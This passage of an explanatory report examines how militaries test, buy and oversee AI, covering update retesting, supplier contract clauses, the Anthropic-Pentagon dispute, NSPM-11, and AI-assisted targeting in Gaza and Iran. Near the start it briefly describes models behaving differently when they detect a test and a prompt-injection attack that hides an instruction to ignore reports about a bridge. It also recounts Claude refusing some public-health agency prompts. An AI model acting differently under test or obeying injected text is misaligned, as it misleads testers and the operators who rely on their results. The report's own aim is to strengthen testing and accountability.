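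A model may also behave differently when it is being tested. The International AI Safety Report 2026 warns that models have become more likely to distinguish test settings from real use. A tidy prompt with invented place names may be enough to reveal a test. Testers can mix test prompts with real requests from past files and compare the error rates. If the model errs on 2% of the test prompts but 6% of the real ones, the 2% figure is not a sound basis for approving it.

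An enemy can also attack a model through the documents it reads. In a prompt injection attack, the enemy hides an instruction in a document, such as to ignore all reports about a certain bridge, and the model may follow it. Kane and Chaudhry want testers to try such attacks and repeat them with every new version.

### Retesting after an update

Suppose engineers build version 4.3 of the launcher software to fix the problem with drilling lorries. Testers run it on a fixed set of 1,000 images and compare its results on each image with those of version 4.1, which is still in service. The results here are invented.

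| | Version 4.3 right | Version 4.3 wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Version 4.1 right | 910 | 30 |
| Version 4.1 wrong | 40 | 20 |

Version 4.3 makes 50 errors and version 4.1 makes 60, but this is weak evidence of improvement. If the two versions were equally good, a gap at least this large would appear about 28% of the time. The 30 new errors in version 4.3 matter more, because operators have learned to watch for the old mistakes but not these. If 25 of them involve fire engines with raised ladders, the update should not go to a strike cell in a city, whatever its average score.

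Engineers should not see all of the fixed tests. If they repeatedly adjust the model to the same images, it will eventually do well on those images without improving on others. Testers can prevent this by keeping some cases secret and adding new ones for each update.

A version that passes can run in "shadow" for a week or two. It processes live video, but operators see only the old version's marks, and testers examine every case where the two versions disagree. This tests the new version on real inputs with little added risk, though it cannot show how operators will react to the new marks.

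If the new version fails only in certain conditions, the Accountable Officer can narrow its operating envelope, for example by allowing version 4.3 in open country and keeping version 4.1 for cities. The ground station should enforce this limit automatically, since a busy operator may forget a restriction written in the manual.

When a fault appears in service, restoring the old version is often the quickest remedy. The unit needs a saved copy of that version and its settings, data formats that still work with it, and operators who remember its faults. The unit should also rehearse and time the switch. Restoring an old version brings back its weaknesses. Version 4.1, for example, misses more camouflaged launchers than version 4.2. If the unit uses a frontier model on a supplier's computers, the old version may no longer be available.

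### When a change should cancel an approval

A change matters to the extent that it affects the system's errors and how people use it. Australia's policy sets no thresholds, so the Accountable Officer should set a limit for each type of dangerous error before approving the system. The approval should lapse when tests no longer show, with the required confidence, that the system stays within those limits.

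Suppose the officer allows the software to mark at most 2% of civilian vehicles as launchers, and testers try each update on 500 civilian vehicles. If the software wrongly marks four, the testers can be 95% confident that the true rate is below about 1.8%, so the approval stands. If it wrongly marks five, the observed rate is only 1%, but the true rate could be as high as 2.1%. The approval should lapse until further tests show that the true rate is within the limit.

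| Change | Effect on the approval |
|---|---|
| A translated menu, with identical results on the fixed tests | Stands |
| Retraining, with every dangerous error still within its limit | Stands after a shadow run, if the Accountable Officer agrees |
| A dangerous error above its limit in one setting | Lapses for that setting |
| A different underlying model, a new task or a new sensor | Lapses; testing restarts at the earliest stage affected |
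| Fewer human checks, or new powers such as sending orders | Lapses; repeat the tests with operators and the operational trial |
| A supplier's update that nobody can explain | Treat it as a different model |

Testers should compare each update with the version the officer originally approved, as well as with the previous version. Five updates that each add 0.3 percentage points would raise an error rate from 1% to 2.5%, even though none would look serious by itself. Testers should also send the results to the legal reviewer, who may need to reopen the weapons review.

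### The Pentagon's test office since 2025

Congress created DOT&E in 1983, after troops in Vietnam had received M16 rifles that malfunctioned. On 27 May 2025, Secretary Hegseth ordered the office cut from 126 civilian posts, 106 of them filled, to 30. He estimated that this would save $300 million a year and described some of the office's functions as redundant, according to Breaking Defense's *Recent DoD changes risk fielding weapons with hidden problems, watchdog warns* (2026). The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits the government for Congress, gives a breakdown by unit in *Weapon Systems Testing* (2026) that adds up to 45 posts in January 2026, just over a third of the original number.

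The office also oversees fewer programmes, down from 265 in fiscal 2024 to 173 in fiscal 2025. Some programmes had ended or merged, so the drop overstates the loss of oversight. But the remaining staff told GAO that they had received more programmes, programmes outside their expertise, or both. GAO found gaps in electronic warfare, among other fields. The cuts also ended contract support from the institute that managed the office's test data, leaving staff without access to the data for about two months, according to a letter from members of Congress that the Office of Senator Elizabeth Warren (2026) published in August.

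New systems increasingly avoid the office's scrutiny by going through fast-track procurement. Scanlon (2026) reports in *Pentagon's push to field weapons faster risks outrunning its own oversight* that the office oversaw only 15 of roughly 110 fast-track programmes in February 2026, although it had received $10.6 million in fiscal 2024 to oversee more of them. The lawmakers quote GAO on concerns that the services may be using this route to avoid operational tests.

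Congress has since required the defense secretary to request enough money for the office to do its legal duties. GAO had also urged the Pentagon in December 2025 to involve testers earlier and test in repeated short cycles. The Pentagon fully agreed with seven of GAO's 13 recommendations, but the lawmakers wrote that it had acted on none of them by August. The public can also see less of the office's work. On 30 July 2026 the office removed the links to 25 years of annual reports from its website, which the Pentagon described as a security measure. The watchdog group POGO found the files themselves still online in mid-August.

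### The case for speed

The January 2026 strategy directs the Pentagon's Chief Digital and AI Office to arrange deliveries from suppliers so that troops can have the latest frontier models "within 30 days of public release", and makes meeting that deadline a primary criterion for buying future models. The strategy does not require every unit to switch, but the office must report monthly on how quickly its priority projects deploy AI. The strategy's waiver board cannot waive operational tests that a statute requires, but it could presumably waive testing rules that exist only in Pentagon policy, including those in Directive 3000.09.

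Hegseth argues that military AI is a race and that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment." In the strategy, the Department of War reasons that models become "smarter and more robust every day", so troops who wait are left with worse ones. It also expects to learn faster from operators in the field than from long development cycles. Air University's *War Department SWAT Team Removes Barriers to Efficient AI Development* quotes Hegseth as saying that obstacles such as test and evaluation are "now treated as operational risks". After the American air campaign against Iran, Stanley (2026) told a House committee on behalf of the Pentagon's AI office that "the question now is not whether it works" but how to extend it to three million users.

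A model can improve on average and still get worse at one vital task, as version 4.3 did with fire engines. The argument from better models is still serious, because a retest may well show that the new version makes fewer mistakes. Learning from operators works well for office tools, whose users can often see and correct a bad answer, but much less well for targeting, where the unit may never find out that it struck the wrong house.

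### Kane and Chaudhry's critique

Kane, a former adviser to Congress, and Chaudhry, of the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on the dangers of AI, accept that many of the old barriers needed to go, but they object that the Pentagon has not built the capacity to test what it now adopts so quickly. It relies on suppliers' own benchmarks. In May 2026, it raised the number of frontier-model suppliers cleared for its most secret networks from one to eight without a matching increase in testing staff. Its Responsible AI Office began to develop clearer testing processes in the spring, then lost staff. Congress had authorised a testing sandbox, an evaluation team and an AI oversight committee, but none of them existed by August.

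According to Kane and Chaudhry, the latest public test results for Maven, the Pentagon's main targeting software, date from 2024. Maven identified objects correctly 60% of the time, compared with 84% for human analysts in the same Army evaluations. It may have improved a great deal since then. The figures also don't separate missed tanks from tractors marked as tanks, a distinction a legal officer would need. Stanley's claim that the technology works is therefore hard to check. Heavy use in a war shows that forces can operate a system at scale, but not how often it is right.

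Kane and Chaudhry would allow faster security clearance, which assesses the danger a program poses to its network, but would still test separately whether the model does its job. They want independent centres to compare models with human analysts on classified data and to measure how carefully operators check output at wartime speed. They also expect testing to speed up adoption, because commanders use systems they trust. The West Point cadets followed an adviser more readily when told that it had been extensively tested. This supports the point about trust, but it also means that describing a system as tested can be dangerous if the tests were poor.

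Some better rules are on the way. In a June 2026 memorandum, the White House gave the Pentagon and the intelligence agencies 120 days, until 3 October, to submit standard methods for testing AI. It also ordered a plan that should include a test range for AI, if Congress provides the money. The methods may be classified, and the memorandum calls for publication only "where appropriate", so the lack of a public version would not prove that officials missed the deadline. The Arms Control Association's *U.S. Signals More Cautious AI Governance* says the demand for rigorous testing departs from earlier guidance, whereas Kane and Chaudhry think the memorandum puts speed first. They also attribute the 30-day target to the memorandum, but its published text contains no such target.

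A Pentagon software instruction that took effect on 8 September requires each part of the department to verify an AI capability's performance before deployment and monitor it in use (Harper, 2026, *Pentagon sets procedures for AI-assisted software development*). Each part decides for itself which risks its AI capabilities pose and how to reduce them.

Thirty days can be enough for some of the testing if the test cases already exist. Suppose a headquarters has 299 realistic cases with known answers for one task, and runs each five times because the model's answers vary. At 15 minutes per answer, grading takes about 374 hours, which three analysts could finish in under four weeks. The results might justify using the new model for background summaries that an analyst will check. But the 30 days would leave no time for tests with operators or a trial against an opposing team, so a targeting cell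 should keep its old model until those are done.

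## Writing the requirements into supplier contracts

A targeting cell can keep using its old model while testers examine the new one only if the supplier still provides the old one. The supplier's engineers also chose the training data, saw which tests failed and know what changed in the latest update. Australia's policy does not bind them, so the contract has to require whatever the Accountable Officer needs from them.

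*Responsible Procurement of Military Artificial Intelligence*, a February 2026 study by Goussac and Boulanin for the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI), advises buyers to start setting requirements before the contract. A buyer first specifies what a system must do, then invites offers. A safeguard left out of the specification may be hard to add later. The contract then sets out what the supplier must deliver and prove, and who is responsible for which failures.

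### The clauses a buyer needs

SIPRI's study recommends what contracts should achieve but does not draft the terms. These clauses would cover the needs of the three requirements.

| Clause | What the supplier agrees to do | Requirement it mainly serves | What goes wrong without it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data and test results | Describe the training data and its gaps; hand over all test results, including failures, by type of object and setting | Lawfulness | A weapons reviewer sees only a flattering average |
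| Right to test | Let the buyer, or an evaluator the buyer chooses, test the system before payment and at any time afterwards | Proportionate controls | The buyer has only the supplier's word |
| Notice of changes | Warn of every change, wait for consent and keep the old version available | All three | Approvals cover a version that no longer exists |
| Logs | Record inputs, outputs and versions in a format the buyer can read and keep | Accountability | Investigators cannot tell whether the model or the operator erred |
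| Help after an incident | Preserve evidence, send engineers within a day and report similar faults that other customers find | Accountability; controls | The fault recurs while lawyers argue about liability |
| Subcontractors | Bind the maker of the model to the same terms | All three | The main contractor promises data it cannot get |
| Exit | Support the system for a fixed period while the buyer moves to another | Proportionate controls | A unit keeps a faulty tool because it has no other |

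The clause on changes needs the most care. It might read: "The supplier will not change the model, its filters, its hidden instructions or its default settings without 60 days' written notice and the Accountable Officer's written consent." Sixty days would give a headquarters the four weeks its analysts need to grade a new model's answers and another month for tests with operators. Urgent security fixes need a shorter notice period, but after such a fix the unit should stop using the system for targeting until testers have repeated the main tests.

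Buyers also need a way to check whether the supplier keeps this promise. If the model runs on the buyer's computers, staff can calculate a cryptographic fingerprint of its files, which changes if anyone alters them. If it runs on the supplier's computers, staff can only look for signs of a change, for instance by running the same prompts every morning and comparing the error rates.

Suppliers will resist some of these requirements. Goussac and Boulanin acknowledge that commercial secrecy limits what companies disclose about their algorithms. But a weapons reviewer rarely needs the source code. An independent evaluator could inspect sensitive training data on the supplier's premises and report only the gaps. Some commercial software licences also forbid customers to publish test results. A defence buyer should strike out any such term because it could prevent one unit from warning another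 about a fault.

Papers from a 2026 lawsuit between the Pentagon and Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, show why a contract has to name the exact model and bind its maker. According to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), Claude refused some prompts from the American public-health agency in 2025 because the agency was using the ordinary commercial version. The Pentagon had Claude Gov, a version for national security work, but got it through other companies' platforms. Anthropic could not see the Pentagon's prompts, which protects secrets but meant that its engineers could not investigate a failure unless officials sent them the logs. A clause on incident help should therefore name who may release logs and require the supplier to keep some engineers cleared to read them.

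### Buying quickly

Armed forces are speeding up their purchasing, which leaves fewer chances to insist on such terms. Goussac and Boulanin describe three examples. In Ukraine, military units can buy directly from Brave1, a state-run online market with more than 1,000 products. Products reportedly go through a legal and ethical review first, but few details are public. The American Replicator programme set out in 2023 to field thousands of cheap autonomous systems within 18 to 24 months, using a purchasing route that avoids the usual federal rules. Britain wants digital programmes delivered within three years, starting with a basic version that the supplier improves once it is in use.

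Goussac and Boulanin, who also interviewed officials, found it difficult to establish how these countries apply their promises on responsible AI at such speeds. They think speed and responsibility can be compatible. Frequent talks with suppliers, for example, give a buyer more chances to ask whether it needs AI for the task. But Goussac and Boulanin warn that suppliers may use those talks to shape what the armed forces ask for.

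Buying in stages suits software that keeps changing, provided the contract lets the buyer test and refuse each stage as a separate delivery. Otherwise a buyer may approve a program that sorts images and three updates later receive one that ranks targets.

A buyer also needs testers to make use of a right to test. Goussac and Boulanin say buyers can either employ experts or pay trusted outsiders. Britain began a trial of the AI Model Arena in November 2025. This shared platform, developed with the company Advai, compares suppliers' models on the ministry's own benchmarks. In 2022 the Pentagon planned standard contract language on independent testing, performance monitoring and remedies for products that forces could not use ethically. By contrast, the "any lawful use" clause that Hegseth ordered in January 2026 covers what the buyer may do with the product.

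### Anthropic's two limits

American defence and intelligence agencies began using Claude in 2024. Anthropic gave the Pentagon looser terms than it gave commercial customers, permitting uses such as analysing foreign intelligence and conducting offensive cyber operations. It still prohibited lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans. Both prohibitions existed only in the contract, and Anthropic had no technical means of enforcing them.

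In autumn 2025, during talks about adding Claude to GenAI.mil, the Pentagon told Anthropic to drop all restrictions and accept "all lawful uses". Anthropic dropped most of them but refused to drop these two. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, told officials that Claude could not yet carry out lethal autonomous warfare reliably, and that existing law was not written for the surveillance that AI makes possible. He repeatedly offered to help the Pentagon move to another supplier.

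On 24 February 2026 Hegseth gave the company three days to agree. He said that if it refused, he would designate it a supply chain risk, or might instead use the Defense Production Act, which lets the government direct private industry, to compel it to supply Claude without the restrictions. Amodei publicly refused two days later, describing some uses as "simply outside the bounds of what today's technology can safely and reliably do".

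On 27 February, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, giving the Pentagon and others six months to phase it out. The same day, Hegseth demanded "full, unrestricted access to Anthropic's models for every LAWFUL purpose" and announced that no company doing business with the military could do any business with Anthropic. On 3 March he formally designated Anthropic a supply chain risk under two separate statutes.

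Under Secretary Emil Michael gave the Pentagon's reasons in a four-page memo. He wrote that Anthropic might disable or alter Claude during a military operation, that the model could contain hidden biases, and that the company had become hostile in the press and had sought "an approval role in the operational decision chain". He later explained that Anthropic's leaders had said at a December meeting that officials would have to call the company in real time for an exception to either prohibition. The district court found no evidence that Anthropic had sought operational restrictions beyond its usage policies. It also accepted Anthropic's unrebutted evidence that the company could not access, alter or shut down a deployed model, and that the Pentagon tested each new model before use.

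### What the courts decided

Anthropic had to sue in two courts because the statutes provide different routes of appeal.

| Date in 2026 | Court | Decision |
|---|---|---|
| 26 March | District court, California | Blocked the president's order, Hegseth's ban and the designation under a 2010 defence procurement law |
| 8 April | D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington | Refused to suspend the designation under a 2018 supply chain law, but sped up the case |
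| 27 August | District court, California | Gave Anthropic final judgment on most of its claims |
| 25 September | D.C. Circuit | Upheld the designation under the 2018 law by two votes to one |

The March injunction did not require the Pentagon to use Claude or stop it from choosing another supplier. According to Clearinghouse's case summary, *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*, the appeals judges in April weighed what they called a "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" against judicial interference in how the Pentagon obtains AI during a war.

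The later rulings differ partly because they apply different statutes. The 2010 law covers sabotage or subversion by an "adversary", and the district court held that Anthropic was not one. The 2018 law covers manipulation by any person. In the D.C. Circuit's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026), Judge Gregory Katsas wrote for the majority that the Pentagon had enough support for treating Claude as a security risk. In *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc*, Frazier (2026) objects that the majority used a dictionary to interpret key parts of the law, even though Congress's own words describe different threats.

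The courts disagree outright on free speech. The district court found that officials punished Anthropic for criticising them publicly. It noted that Michael emailed Amodei that "we are very close here" the day after the formal designation, which is hard to reconcile with a fear of sabotage. The D.C. Circuit majority attributed the designation to the contract terms Anthropic refused, not to its speech, as Reason's *Anthropic’s “Supply Chain Risk” Designation Stemmed from Its Refusing to Agree* (2026) explains.

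The designation under the 2018 law therefore still stands, and the Pentagon may exclude Claude from its systems, including those its contractors run. The August judgment went against the wider measures, such as the ban on unrelated business with defence contractors. On 13 October Anthropic asked all the judges of the D.C. Circuit to rehear the case. They had not decided by 20 November, when Morse predicted in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* (2026) that they would agree. CCIA, a technology trade association that supported Anthropic in court, complains in *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026) that other suppliers cannot be sure which contract demands might lead to a similar designation.

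### Whether "lawful" is limit enough

The argument for "all lawful uses" is that people who can be held accountable should decide how force is used. Voters can remove a president, Congress can change the law or withhold money, and a court martial can try an officer, but nobody elects the head of a software company. A supplier that decides which lawful operations may go ahead takes over part of a military decision, while the commander still has to answer for the result.

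Limits set by suppliers can also fail in practice. "Lethal autonomous warfare" has no settled definition, so a ship's crew that lets software shoot down incoming missiles might be breaching a ban on it, and could not consult the supplier during the attack. If each of the eight suppliers on the Pentagon's most secret networks had its own list of forbidden uses, an operation that combined models from three of them would have to comply with all three lists.

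Government lawyers added that a signature would not have been enough, because a company that disapproved of a use could secretly train its next model to reflect its own views, and testers might miss this. At the hearing in May, Judge Neomi Rao called the technology "a fundamental black box", according to Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*. The district court replied that the same is true of every supplier's models.

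The case for a supplier setting limits on how its AI is used starts from gaps in the law. No treaty specifically regulates autonomous weapons, and a defense secretary can rewrite the American directive on them. Surveillance law has gaps too. An agency could lawfully buy location records, shopping data and public posts about a million people. Its staff could never read it all, but a model could work out where each person sleeps, worships and protests. Legislators who allowed the separate purchases may never have considered what the data would reveal when combined.

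A model's maker may also know facts that determine whether a use is lawful. If a model often mistakes civilians for fighters, letting it choose targets unsupervised may be unlawful even if the contract permits it. Amodei told officials that his proposals came from understanding the models' "capabilities, edge cases, and failure modes". A weapons reviewer needs this kind of evidence, and a buyer who dismisses it as politics could approve an unlawful use in good faith.

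Anthropic's limit on autonomous warfare rested largely on a claim about reliability, which tests could confirm or refute. Such a limit belongs in the operating envelope, and the buyer should be able to lift it when independent tests show that the model is reliable enough. The limit on surveillance mostly concerned what a government may do to its own citizens. A company's engineers can explain what a model makes possible, but they have no special authority to decide what the law should allow. Until legislators decide, a company can decline to sell for that purpose and the government can buy elsewhere.

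A contractual ban is weak protection if the supplier cannot see how the buyer uses the model. Its main value may be that officials who ignore it have to break a written promise, which could leave a record.

An Australian buyer cannot rely on "all lawful uses" as the only limit, because lawfulness is just the first of Defence's three requirements. A better clause would allow any lawful use within the tested operating envelope and let the Accountable Officer extend that envelope after new tests. The supplier could record an objection for any later investigation, but could not veto the extension or require Defence to call it during an operation.

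### The June 2026 memorandum

The White House turned much of the Pentagon's position into general policy with NSPM-11, the presidential memorandum of 5 June. It covers military and intelligence agencies and has four "pillars".

| Pillar | What agencies must do | Lawfulness | Accountability | Testing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adoption | Give staff the most advanced models "without delay" | Lawyers have more uses to check | Officials must accept risks sooner | Less time for it |
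| Adaptation | Adapt commercial or open-source models from varied suppliers | A new purpose may bring in new law | Adapter and maker may blame each other | Testers must examine the adapted version |
| Assurance | Ensure that systems are reliable and controllable | Systems must operate within law and policy | Officials keep control over changes | Expressly required |
| Accountability | Avoid censorship, ideological bias and unlawful surveillance | Existing law sets the limit on surveillance | Commanders and agency heads answer | No test for bias specified |

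The law firm Crowell & Moring expects agencies to turn the pillars into contract requirements, according to its 2026 client note, *National Security Memorandum Aims to Accelerate Deployment of AI*.

Under the assurance pillar, agencies must ensure that no company has the capability to "prevent use of, disable or degrade, or materially modify" a system without the government's knowledge and approval. This helps testers because a supplier could no longer secretly replace a model they had approved. But if a model runs on a company's own servers, a contract can only forbid the company to switch it off. To remove the capability, the government would have to run the model on computers it controls.

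Because a supplier may not disable a system on its own authority, officials are also responsible for stopping a dangerous model. If a supplier discovers that an update makes the model confuse ambulances with troop carriers, the contract should oblige it to warn a duty officer immediately. The agency needs someone on duty at all hours with the power to switch the system off.

The effect on limits like Anthropic's is less clear. The memorandum does not mention usage policies, and prohibiting a use by contract does not give a company the technical ability to prevent it. Officials could still read "prevent use of" to cover such terms. NSPM-11 also rescinded its 2024 predecessor and the associated guidance, which had listed prohibited uses of AI. A president can therefore remove a limit that exists only in executive policy by signing a new document. EPIC, a privacy group, accuses the administration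 of paying "lip service" to constitutional rights and privacy law in *White House Publishes National Security Presidential Memorandum, Removing Guardrails on AI* (2026). The memorandum gives nobody a right to enforce its promises in court.

As far as the law permits, agency heads must end contracts with companies that have "repeatedly demonstrated a pattern of conduct" inconsistent with the four pillars. This includes work as a subcontractor. Agency heads may grant exceptions of up to a year, including for testing, and must report each one to the White House within 30 days.

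The power to terminate a contract gives officials a strong remedy against a supplier that secretly alters a model or hides its faults. It could also discourage honest warnings, because the memorandum does not define a "pattern of conduct" and a company might fear that repeatedly reporting its model's weaknesses would count as one. Buyers can reduce that fear by stating in the contract that reporting a fault or advising against a use will never be grounds for termination.

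## What targeting in Gaza and Iran shows

On 28 February 2026, the United States began an air campaign against Iran, using Anthropic's Claude to help pick targets. President Trump had ordered federal agencies to stop using the company's technology the day before. Israel had already used AI targeting software in Gaza. The Australian policy binds neither state, but the two campaigns are the best evidence of how its requirements would work in a war fought at similar speed. Much of that evidence comes from unnamed officials, so it is important to separate their claims from what each party has publicly admitted.

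### Lavender in Gaza

In April 2024 the journalist Yuval Abraham described a system called Lavender in +972 Magazine and Local Call, citing six unnamed Israeli intelligence officers. They said that Lavender rated Gaza's residents by how likely they were to belong to an armed group, and that at its peak it listed about 37,000 people as suspected militants. According to them, officers often approved a name in about 20 seconds, long enough to confirm that the target was a man, despite knowing that about 10% of the names were wrong. A related system, the Gospel (Habsora in Hebrew), recommended buildings as targets.

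The Israeli military confirmed that Lavender exists but described it as "a database whose purpose is to cross-reference intelligence sources", according to The Cove. It rejected the reported figures as "baseless in fact" and said its directives require analysts to verify each target independently. In both accounts, a person approved each target, but the accounts differ on whether that person really checked anything.

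If the officers' figures are right, the list wrongly included about 3,700 people, though the figures do not show how many of them Israel attacked. Checking that a target was a man would have caught few of these errors, since most of the people wrongly listed were presumably men too. One officer spending 20 seconds on each name could have approved the whole list in 26 eight-hour shifts, compared with more than 1,500 shifts at 20 minutes a name.

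The Cove's contributor argues that an army needs a written procedure for approving such recommendations even if the true figures were 200 seconds, 1% and 3,700 names. The contributor is right about the procedure, but the figures still matter for judging whether the attacks were lawful. Under the contributor's figures, 37 people would have been wrongly listed instead of the 3,700 implied by the reported ones, and officers would have had enough time to look at some other evidence.

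In December 2024 The New York Times described an order of 7 October 2023 that let mid-ranking officers approve strikes expected to endanger up to 20 civilians each. But the claims about Lavender's approval times and error rate still rest mainly on the six officers' accounts, and the military has not released the logs that could confirm or refute them.

### Maven and Claude in Iran

US Central Command, which runs American operations in the Middle East, used Claude inside the Maven Smart System, a platform from the software company Palantir. Kane and Chaudhry report that Claude helped generate and rank roughly 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours, more than double the pace at the start of the 2003 invasion of Iraq. In *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran*, Klare (2026) reports that senior officials said Maven identified top-priority targets and helped choose the weapons.

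The campaign involved 13,000 strikes in 38 days, or about 342 a day, according to Pentagon data. That figure is not directly comparable with the 1,000 targets, because one target may take several strikes and some listed targets are never attacked. It is also unclear how many of the first day's targets were new, and how much of the work Claude did compared with the rest of Maven.

### The strike on the school in Minab

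On the first morning, two cruise missiles hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh primary school in Minab, in southern Iran. A UN fact-finding mission counted 157 dead, including 123 children, while Iranian state media reported 182 dead. President Trump blamed Iran, but The New York Times (2026) reported on 11 March that a preliminary US military inquiry had found the United States responsible. The school building had once been part of the Revolutionary Guard naval base next door, and Central Command officers had set the coordinates using outdated data from the Defense Intelligence Agency.

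Later reports describe several missed chances to catch the error. The military missed an analyst's note identifying the site as a school, a failure The Decoder links to unconnected databases. Military records still listed the site as a Revolutionary Guard facility, and Maven recommended it for attack on the first day, according to Bloomberg's sources in EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026). The sources also said the Pentagon's specialists in preventing civilian harm never assessed the site, which Bloomberg linked partly to staff cuts.

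Three sources told CNN that the Pentagon's target-development platform had repeatedly warned users to re-verify old intelligence, but that officials bypassed the warnings for "expediency", according to The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals* (2026). The sources said this contributed directly to the Minab school strike.

The Pentagon has confirmed none of this in a published report. Central Command received the findings of an independent investigation in April, according to a CNN story carried by KEYT, and an official attributed the later delay to failures that went back years. On 20 October Hegseth said there was "still an investigation ongoing", in remarks posted by Rupar (2026). No report appeared to have been published by early December. American responsibility is well supported but not formally admitted, and the details of how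 the mistake happened remain allegations.

Geo News' *UN mission finds grounds to believe US committed war crimes in Iran* (2026) reports that the UN mission went further in September, finding "reasonable grounds" to believe that the strike was a war crime. This standard is lower than the proof a criminal court needs. A prosecutor could argue that anyone who knowingly bypassed the warnings was reckless and not just mistaken.

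### Whether AI played a part

In March, officials told The New York Times that human error was a more likely cause than AI. Later reports suggest that both may have contributed. The old record already had the wrong label for the school, and Maven reportedly turned it into a recommendation to attack. Someone compiling the target list by hand from the same record could have included the school too. No report says that software mistook an image of the school for a base.

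However, Maven may have made the mistake harder to catch. Bloomberg's sources said that some Central Command staff trusted its recommendations too much, and that work on target lists that took hours in earlier wars now took minutes. The experiments on automation bias make overtrust plausible. The sources took part in the internal review, so they were well placed to know, but insiders can have reasons to blame a tool or their colleagues.

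David Petraeus, a retired general, said in October that he believed a person had made the final decision. His view fits Bloomberg's report that Maven informed a human decision and did not order the attack. It is not known whether Claude handled this target.

The Asser Institute's *Three questions regarding the US’ strike on the Minab school in Iran* points out that planners can choose which data platforms like Maven use and set them to flag old records. It argues that, if Maven did receive outdated data, the failure was a preventable configuration error. If CNN's sources are right, at least some of the flags worked and people overrode them. The remedy would then be to control who may override a warning and require them to record why, since more warnings would not help.

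### The same questions for both campaigns

The public answers to four basic questions are thin.

| Question | Lavender in Gaza | Maven and Claude in Iran |
|---|---|---|
| Did lawyers review the tool itself? | Not public | Not public |
| Who was accountable for each strike? | Not public | Commanders, under US doctrine; no names published for Minab |
| What did reviewers see, and for how long? | Alleged: about 20 seconds, mainly to confirm a man; the military denies it | Alleged: warnings about old data; time per target not public |
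| What testing is on record? | Alleged: a manual check of several hundred names | Image-recognition results from 2024; nothing public on target recommendations |

States rarely publish their legal reviews, so either government may have conducted one without disclosing it. Both could also argue that software which only recommends targets needs no weapons review.

American doctrine specifies what kind of person decides on a strike, but several other people contributed to the error at Minab, including someone who left a wrong record uncorrected and someone else who allowed users to bypass the warnings. The commander who approved the strike may not have known about either problem. Under the Australian policy, the Accountable Officer for the platform would have to explain why bypassing a warning was so easy. The Asser Institute fears that AI could make it hard to work out what went wrong and hold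 anyone accountable. Insiders have already described the record, the recommendation and the warnings at Minab, so the main obstacle for the public is that the Pentagon has not released its findings.

The reported test of Lavender was useful but narrow. According to +972's sources, intelligence staff checked several hundred names by hand about two weeks into the war, and the army approved wide use after finding that 90% were correct. If they checked 300 names, the true error rate could plausibly have been between about 7% and 14%. The check assessed whether people had links to Hamas, but not whether each person was a lawful target or who else would be in the house when it was bombed.

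*Deadly Iran school strike casts shadow over Pentagon’s AI targeting push* (Livingstone, 2026) reports that Maven recognised objects in images with about 60% accuracy in 2024, falling below 30% in conditions such as bad weather. These figures have little bearing on the Minab error, which came from a written record. An ordinary test might have marked the Minab recommendation as correct if the testers had taken their answers from the same database, which listed the school as a base. A better test would include, say, 50 former barracks that are now schools or clinics, and count how many of these changes the system and its users catch.

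Even correct recognition can lead to civilian deaths. Shabibi (2026) reports in *When the U.S. Military Implemented AI, Civilian Deaths Rose* that Maven detected a vehicle American staff had missed during the 2019 raid in Syria that killed the Islamic State leader Abu Bakr al-Baghdadi. The ground commander called in an attack, which killed two men and tore off a third man's arm. The survivor said they were farm labourers on their way home, but the US military rejected his claim. Maven had correctly detected a vehicle, but it could not identify the people inside.

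In a companion analysis, *Maven's dawn* (2026), Shabibi found no evidence that Maven's early use in Somalia reduced civilian harm. Harm rose after Maven was introduced, which weakens claims that it made strikes safer there. The timing alone does not show that Maven caused the rise, because the United States also loosened its rules for strikes in Somalia in 2017.

### How many reviewers a thousand targets need

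Suppose a reviewer spends 20 minutes on each target, enough to open the file, compare two sources and look at a recent image. A thousand targets then take about 333 hours. Finishing them within 24 hours would take 42 people, each working an eight-hour shift.

| Targets in a day | Minutes for each | Total hours | Reviewers working without pause | Reviewers on eight-hour shifts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
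| 1,000 | 20 | 333 | 14 | 42 |
| 1,000 | 2 | 33 | 2 | 5 |
| 342 | 20 | 114 | 5 | 15 |
| 5,000 | 20 | 1,667 | 70 | 209 |

The third row uses the campaign's average number of strikes a day and counts each strike as one target. The last row uses a daily figure from the book *Project Maven*, which Kane and Chaudhry cite to show how much the program has since accelerated.

Checking 1,000 targets in a day at 20 minutes each would take 42 people on eight-hour shifts. A command fighting a major war could have that many reviewers, so the number of targets alone does not prove that nobody checked them. But 20 minutes is an assumption, and some targets need far longer. If one in ten also needed a new image and four more hours of analysis, the total would rise from 333 hours to 733, or 92 people on eight-hour shifts.

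Extra reviewers do not give the person who approves the strikes more time. One commander who approved 1,000 targets in 24 hours would have about 86 seconds for each, even without sleeping. Ten commanders splitting those targets would have about 14 minutes for each. Sharing the work is sensible, but investigators then need a record of which commander approved which target.

Public accounts of the Iran campaign do not give the number of reviewers. To judge whether the checks were adequate, an investigator would need to know:

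- how many analysts, lawyers and civilian-harm specialists worked each shift, and what other duties they had;
- how many of the 1,000 targets were new, and when someone had last verified the others;
- how long each reviewer had each file open, and which images and warnings appeared;
- how many targets reviewers rejected or sent back for more work;
- how many commanders had authority to approve strikes, and how many each approved.

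The second item could change the answer completely, because if staff had properly checked 900 targets in the weeks before the war, only 100 would have needed full review on the first day. At 20 minutes per target, seven analysts working five days a week could check 900 in just over a week. But Minab shows why an old approval is not enough, since a building can become a school while its record stays the same.

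### Bad practice or impossible speed

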